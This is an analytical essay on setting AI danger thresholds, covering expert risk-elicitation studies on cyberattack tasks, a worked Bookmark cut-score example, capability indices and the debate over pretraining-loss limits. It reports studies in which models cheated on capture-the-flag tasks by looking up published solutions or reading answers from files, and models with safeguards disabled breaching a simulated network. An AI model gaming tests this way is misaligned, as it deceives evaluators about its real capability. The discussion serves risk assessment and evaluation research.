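Once AI tasks are in order of difficulty, experts still have to read them and decide where the danger begins. No published panel seems to have done this with the Bookmark method, based on a brief search of preprints and the web in December 2026. The nearest equivalents are two studies by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, in which cybersecurity experts judged AI tasks in order from easiest to hardest. SaferAI designed both studies to estimate risk and didn't ask the experts to recommend a threshold.

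### A pilot with five tasks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about one step of a hypothetical attack on a large company. In the scenario, a criminal group uses deceptive, targeted emails to get into the company's systems, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed with the malware, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group had full use of an AI model.

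The experts judged the model's capability by one task at a time. The organisers chose five of Cybench's 40 tasks, all related to writing malware, and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had taken. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this were the hardest task the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. They also knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 percent.

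SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were being asked. That left five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The table gives their final estimates in percent.

| Task | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Mean of the five |
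|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 | 27 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 | 36 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the group's chance from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. But none of the five experts' final estimates for the hardest task fell within that higher range, since three chose 70 percent or more and two chose 38. The range surrounds the average of these high and low estimates. The median cut in the 2004 literacy session was similarly a value that no panelist chose.

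Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B argued that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. Discussion within the groups seems to have strengthened this split. By the last task, one member of Group B had decided to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. Another member, who left early, lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75 percent to 30 percent after talking to the group. Because each group talked only among itself, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

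Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a step with and without AI. They don't think more puzzles would settle whether Group A or Group B was closer to the truth, but an uplift study could show this directly.

The estimates also show that the experts disagreed about the order of the tasks. Two members of Group A gave a lower risk for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one, which, taken literally, means that a more capable model would be less dangerous. One of them explained that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity, so a model that could solve the shorter one might be more useful to an attacker. This is the same disordinality seen in school panels, and a single bookmark would have hidden it. The estimates may still understate the disagreement, because some participants felt inclined to raise their figure each time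 they moved to the next task.

The experts also wanted to know whether the model could solve a task consistently or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. The instructions did not specify a response probability, so each expert had to assume one.

### Cybench scores since the pilot

When SaferAI ran the pilot, the strongest models reliably solved most Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest team up to 32 minutes, but few that had taken longer. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models.

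The pilot's estimates therefore can't distinguish between today's leading models, since they would all sit at or near the top of its scale. Newer tests include much harder tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger defences than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. This answers part of Group B's objection, because the models succeeded at a connected operation and not just at isolated puzzles. It doesn't establish how much a criminal group would gain from using them.

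High scores on Cybench also need checking, because solutions to its puzzles are on the internet. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 tasks of medium difficulty. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without signs of cheating, such as searching for a published solution or reading the answer from a file.

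The lower figure probably understates what the models can do, since a model that finds the answer online doesn't have to work it out. When models were told that cheating meant automatic failure, the number of clean passes rose from 132 to 174 out of 506, or 34 percent. Mythos Preview was not among the 22 models, so the study doesn't show that its perfect score is inflated. But the study does show a weakness in rating a model by the hardest task it has solved, because a single answer copied from the web could move the model from the bottom of the scale to the top.

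### The follow-up with nine experts and AI estimators

The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), went beyond malware and modeled nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

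Human experts judged only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang of about ten people holds a small business to ransom. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each was asked to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or about 50 estimates in total. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They worked in their own time, met for a discussion, and then revised their answers.

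The experts still disagreed when they had more time. They differed far more over numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than over probabilities, and their estimates of those quantities spread further apart as the tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor. Another gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. The experts' stated uncertainty also didn't reliably identify the outliers. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the plausible ranges with the distance from the group's average, and the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

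For the other eight attacks, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. They compared its estimates with the human panel's on the ransom case. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. These factors multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. If a regulator set a threshold from the AI's estimates, safeguards would start later than under the human panel's. The AI's answers also varied less across personas than the experts' answers did, which may only mean that the personas were too similar. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

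### Fitting a real model into the order

Some of the estimates relied on Cybench and others on BountyBench. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built BountyBench from 25 real software systems and 40 flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. Murray and colleagues used its hardest type of task, in which the AI has to discover a flaw for itself.

BountyBench has no equivalent of Cybench's solving times, and the researchers found that bounty size was a poor guide to difficulty. They had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring their difficulty, by estimating how long a human would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They merged the four lists into one ranking of 47 tasks and asked a security expert to check part of it. The ranking didn't use any AI system's results on the tasks.

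Those results fit the ranking badly. The best agent at the time, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the model o3, found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The experts had judged models that could solve every task up to a certain rank, but this agent had no such cutoff. To assign it one, the researchers added up the five ranks, which made 113, and found the longest run of ranks starting at 1 that added up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had solved two of those tasks and three that were ranked much harder.

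Murray and colleagues call their procedure imperfect and acknowledge that models fail some tasks ranked as easy and pass some ranked as hard. The mismatch may be worse than this suggests. The five tasks that one agent solved have an average rank of 22.6, close to the 24 expected if the ranking were unrelated to difficulty. Five successes are too few to prove the ranking useless, but they provide almost no evidence for it.

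Adding up ranks can also place agents with equal scores at different levels. An agent that found the five flaws ranked easiest would be at level 5, while the other agent, which also found five, would be at level 14. Under the Rasch model, both would have the same estimated ability because each solved five tasks.

The researchers also had to approximate because the human experts had judged only five BountyBench tasks. They matched level 14 to one of these, a flaw in the program LibreChat, which they describe as ranked 13th. Their list of tasks ranks it 16th. If the list is right, they should have placed the agent at the next easier task the experts had judged, which is ranked 3rd.

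Something similar happened with Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99 percent of the tasks that took the fastest team less than 21 minutes, half of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14 percent of the longer ones. Two of the researchers' three methods placed the model at a 45-minute task. The human experts hadn't judged that task, so the researchers used the experts' estimates for an 11-minute one, which is an extreme case of the Bookmark method's gap error.

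A better question would describe a model by its success rates on tasks of every length. Experts could, for example, estimate the risk from a model that solves 99 percent of the short tasks, half of the medium ones and 14 percent of the long ones. Mapmark panelists similarly judge a borderline student's success rates on groups of items. The experts would no longer have to imagine a model from the hardest task it can solve, or guess how reliably it solves that task.

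### Reading a cut from risk estimates

SaferAI's experts gave a risk estimate for every task instead of placing a bookmark in a booklet, so there is no cut score until someone decides how much risk is tolerable.

Two possible limits on the group's chance of success with malware are 35 and 50 percent. The chance without AI is 25 percent, so if nothing else about the attack changed, a rise to 35 percent would increase the expected harm by 40 percent, and a rise to 50 percent would double it. For either limit, the cut is the first task with a pilot estimate above it.

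| Estimates used | Limit of 35 percent | Limit of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five experts | 42-minute task | 330-minute task |
| Median of the five experts | 244-minute task | 244-minute task |
| Mean of Group A | 42-minute task | 244-minute task |
| Mean of Group B | 330-minute task | none of the five |

Raising the limit from 35 to 50 percent moves the cut from the second task to the last if the mean is used, but doesn't move it if the median is used. The median estimate for the 42-minute task is exactly 35 percent, so it doesn't exceed the lower limit, and the next median that does is for the 244-minute task. Five experts are too few to support a cut that depends on such details. The gap between the groups would remain with a larger panel, though, as long as the experts still disagreed about what puzzles show.

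This approach is attractive because security experts estimate the risk, and a government or company separately decides how much of it to accept. If it later decides to accept more or less risk, it can set a new cut using the same estimates, without calling the experts back. In a bookmark session, the risk tolerance is implicit in the wording of the trigger, so experts who read the wording differently may be disagreeing about policy without noticing.

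But a limit on risk is only as reliable as the risk estimates. Some participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when a limit has been exceeded. The survey also says companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below the limit. A company that saw the table above before choosing its limit could pick one that its current model didn't exceed. To prevent this, it would have to announce the limit before the experts met.

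To place a bookmark, the experts only have to decide which tasks a model that fits the trigger could do, which is a judgment about computer security. They don't have to predict how many criminals would use the model, or how well.

### A bookmark session for AI, worked through

Suppose a developer has promised tighter security once a model can take over a small company's network without human help. The developer has 64 tasks and has estimated their difficulties by fitting the Rasch model to the results of about 30 AI models. Because an attacker would get only one or two tries, the developer uses RP50, where a task's location equals its difficulty.

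The booklet contains eight of the tasks, to keep the example short. All the figures are invented. The last column gives the predicted success rate of a new model with an estimated ability of 1.2.

| Page | Task | Location | New model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify outdated software on a server | −1.6 | 94% |
| 2 | Exploit a published flaw in it | −0.7 | 87% |
| 3 | Recover passwords from a captured file | −0.1 | 79% |
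| 4 | Gain full control of one machine | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | Move from that machine to another | 1.0 | 55% |
| 6 | Take over the server that manages all accounts | 1.5 | 43% |
| 7 | Do the same while monitoring software is running | 2.1 | 29% |
| 8 | Carry out the whole attack from outside | 2.9 | 15% |

Seven security experts each imagine a model that only just meets the trigger, and mark the first task it would have less than a 50% chance of completing. They mark pages 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, so the median is page 7. The cut is 1.5, the location of the task on page 6, because Lin's convention uses the task before the median bookmark.

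The new model, at 1.2, is below the cut. But both numbers are uncertain, for three reasons:

- The experts disagree. Their individual cuts have a standard deviation of 0.51 logits, which gives a standard error of 0.19 for the mean and about 0.24 for the median.
- The location of the task on page 6 is an estimate. With 30 models, its standard error is about 0.4.
- The model's ability is an estimate too. With 64 tasks spread over this range, its standard error is about 0.3. (With only the eight tasks in the booklet, it would be 0.85.)

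The model's 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 1.8, and the cut's from 0.6 to 2.4, so they overlap almost completely. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between model and cut is

√(0.24² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.55

The model is 0.3 below the cut, or about half a standard error. If the errors are roughly normal and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 30 percent chance that it is really above the cut.

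Whether 30 percent is enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model is above the cut, and suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is L times as bad as applying them needlessly. The developer should apply them when p × L is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the safeguards apply only above a probability of 50 percent, which excludes this model. If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent and the safeguards apply to this model. This is equivalent to lowering the estimated ability at which they apply from 1.5 to 1.03. The developer should fix this ratio, L, in advance for the same reason it should fix a risk limit in advance.

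The developer could also gather more evidence by running the model 100 times on the task on page 6. If the model succeeded 30 times, the 95 percent interval for its success rate would be about 21 to 39 percent, well below the required 50 percent. This comparison doesn't depend on the estimated location of the task or the model's estimated ability. Because it rests on a single task, the developer should repeat it with the tasks on either side, and should use the strongest scaffold available for all the runs. Estimating the model's ability more precisely would help less. Even if thousands of extra tasks removed all the uncertainty about that ability, the chance that it was above the cut would fall only from about 30 to 26 percent, because the other two errors would remain.

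None of this would help if the experts split as SaferAI's did. Suppose four of them thought that control of one machine was nearly enough and marked page 5, while the other three marked page 8. The median would be page 5 and the cut 0.5, and the model would be well above it. If one of the four changed sides, the median would be page 8 and the cut 2.1, and the same model would be well below it. Because the result would depend on which camp had one more member, the developer would do better to publish both cuts with the reasons for each and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the trigger.

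## Capability indices in AI developers' threshold decisions

Anthropic already uses item response theory as part of its decisions about safeguards, but without a Bookmark panel. It puts its models' benchmark results on a single scale and checks whether the scores have begun to rise faster than before. This check tracks how quickly its best models are improving, whereas a Bookmark panel decides the point on a scale at which the danger begins.

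According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer still has to decide which test results would indicate that a model has such a capability, and an index is one way to summarise those results.

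### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its method, which treats whole benchmarks as items:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve from the two-parameter model, C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 2.0 but have slopes of 1 and 5, a model with a capability of 2.3 scores 57 percent on the first and 82 percent on the second.

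Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlapping benchmarks link the scale as shared tasks do, so it can include both an old model and a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch's current scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026), so one original unit is worth about 24 points.

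The hardest benchmarks pose the same problem as tasks that few models solve. Nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### What a point on the index requires

A school panelist can turn to the bookmarked page and read the item there, but an ECI score of 160 doesn't correspond to a single task that someone could read. The closest equivalent to an item is a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, and a model's average score on it doesn't show which of them the model can solve.

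Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a capability number alone is not very informative. They suggest two ways to interpret it. One is to compare it with a familiar gap, such as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The other is to convert it into a time horizon, for which they fitted

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

in minutes. On Epoch's current scale, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. The formula accounts for 85 percent of the variation in log horizons among the models they had, all from 2025 or earlier, but it conveys only the length of the tasks and not the skills they need.

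A single number can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular trigger. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. A cut at 165 would apply only to Astra on the general index and only to Fable 5.1 on the software scale. For a trigger about automating AI research, which involves a lot of programming, the choice of index would determine which company had to act.

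Domain scores like those used in Mapmark could partly remedy this. The formula predicts a model's score on each benchmark for any proposed cut, so organisers could show panelists the predicted scores in cybersecurity, biology and programming, along with examples of tasks that models near the cut do and don't solve. This would give the panelists something to judge, but adding the examples would mean rebuilding part of the ordered booklet that the index had replaced.

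### Anthropic's test of the slope

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company counts a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. Fixed tests had become less useful for judging whether AI had reached this threshold. According to a comment quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, all the AI research tests in one of the company's system cards were close to saturation.

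Anthropic tracks the rate with its own version of the index, called AECI. The web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method places internal and external benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. Outsiders can't recompute scores that depend on internal benchmarks, and AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend set by earlier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a straight line to the scores of eight earlier frontier models, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, is only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not advance the frontier and does not affect Anthropic's calculation of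 the slope.

The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst breaks the trend line. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, which is less than a doubling. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

The later break leaves only about two months of progress to measure. Over that period, a one-point error in a model's score changes the slope by about 6 points a year, more than a third of the old rate. The release date matters just as much. If a company postponed a model by two months, doubling the interval since the previous model, the slope between them would fall by half even though neither model had changed.

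Anthropic also had to judge what caused the jump, and in April it credited human research rather than help from AI. An informal staff poll with 130 responses suggested that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive, but the company estimated that they would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold increase in productivity would already make progress 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much research depends on people's work and how much on computing power, which no capability index measures.

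Staff surveys have their own weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

### METR's assessment and the November decision

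In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

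METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the question with access to Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the AECI estimates behind this conclusion. The table compares them with Anthropic's own figures from April.

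| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| April, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| April, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| November, progress since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| November, range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| November, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

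The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with this uncertainty. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, METR's main estimate implies roughly an even chance that the true ratio is above 2. Under the rule from the previous section, a developer that considers a missed threshold twice as bad as a needless safeguard should act once the chance reaches one in three. So a developer with even a modest preference for caution would not have needed to settle whether the figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

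Whether a policy counts all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI makes a larger difference. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so counting only that part would reduce a total of 1.9 to about 1.7. A policy with a slope threshold therefore has to specify both the limit and whose contribution counts toward it.

METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

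Acting on an expectation of faster progress is the cautious choice, since the slope of a capability index becomes clear only after that progress has happened. But outsiders can't easily check such an expectation. The literacy committee, by contrast, published every panelist's bookmarks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

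A slope threshold also needs a fixed baseline. If a company compared each year's pace of improvement with the previous year's, a permanent doubling of the pace would cross the threshold only in the first year, even though models kept improving at the faster pace. A fixed cut score doesn't have this problem, because a model that passes it stays above it.

### The exchange over limits on pretraining loss

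In the same month, OpenAI proposed a different measure that would work more like a cut score. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token (a word or part of one), take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

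loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens would have a loss of 0.77. A lower loss is better, and the measure has no 100 percent ceiling.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

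Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published his own company's curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces his figures for OpenAI's models.

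| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also highlights the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

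Kaplan also objected that developers could change their measured loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He cautioned that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable between companies. A common limit would need a shared data set.

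*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki had already named himself: comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical evaluations, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the lowest possible loss. The lack of a link to evaluations is the most serious for standard setting. Experts can argue about whether a network intrusion is dangerous, but they cannot judge a loss of 0.89 without knowing what models at that level have done.

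Larsen and colleagues add that a model that never uses the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time and give developers a standard to improve.

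Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes others, such as the share of research that AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone has to decide what to do when they conflict, as loss and AECI do for o3 and GPT-4.5.

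### Whether the scales have equal intervals

Every statement about a slope assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. (He is not the Lewis who helped develop the Bookmark method.) A degree Celsius is the same increase in heat at any temperature, whereas in his view a benchmark score can show that one model is better than another but can't show how much better.

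Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their index, at a steady rate. By their own conversion, the same progress multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so a one-hour horizon would grow to 7.6 hours after one year and 58 hours after two. That is a gain of 6.6 hours in the first year and 50 in the second. A company that measured progress in hours would therefore report that it had become more than seven times as fast, even though the index showed no change in the rate.

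The logistic curve determines the intervals on the ECI scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit, and an improvement from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Gregory Lewis says that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. He considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

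He is more worried about the benchmarks. Their designers want tests to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower ranges of ability, scores on each one would still climb quickly. The statistical model can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the results determine only a rank order.

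This seriously weakens a threshold of "twice as fast". METR's ratio of 1.9 compares points gained near the top of the AECI scale with points gained lower down. If a point near the top represented only half as much capability as one lower down, the acceleration would disappear. If it represented twice as much, the rate of progress would have nearly quadrupled. The benchmark scores alone cannot rule out either possibility.

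Other measures give some support to the view that progress has sped up. In April, Epoch AI tested four of them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. It found none in the fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Gregory Lewis suspects that the same artefact affects both the index and time horizons. If so, agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

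A developer could avoid the problem by measuring acceleration in time. If a research project takes ten weeks without AI and five with it, AI has doubled the speed of the work, regardless of the scale used for capability. Measuring this would require randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without AI, which is slow and expensive. Such trials would also miss projects that nobody would attempt without AI. But they would test directly whether AI caused the speedup, and they wouldn't rely on employees' impressions.

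The objection applies much less to a bookmark cut. In the five-item example, a model of ability 1.2 was above a cut of 0.81. Cubing every number on the scale would stretch some intervals and shrink others, but the model would still be above the cut, at 1.73 against 0.53. The decision depends on whether the model reaches the required success rate on the marked task, which relabelling the scale can't change.

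Some steps in the Bookmark method, such as averaging the panelists' cuts, depend on the intervals between values on the ability scale and not just on their order. Suppose three panelists set cuts of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.7, and a model has an ability of 1.1. The model is above the mean cut of 1.0, but if every value is cubed, which preserves their order, the model is at 1.33 and falls below the new mean of 1.85. It is above the median on both scales, which is a reason to prefer the median. The adjustment for the response probability also depends on the shape of the curve. Replacing the logistic curve with a closely matched normal one moves an RP67 location only from 0.71 to 0.75 units above the difficulty, but it moves an RP1 location from 4.6 to 4.0 units below it. This is another reason to measure very low success rates by repeated runs.

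A Bookmark cut score requires a stable order of tasks, which a general index doesn't guarantee. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rank in opposite orders on the general and software scales, and changing the intervals on either scale would not make the rankings agree.
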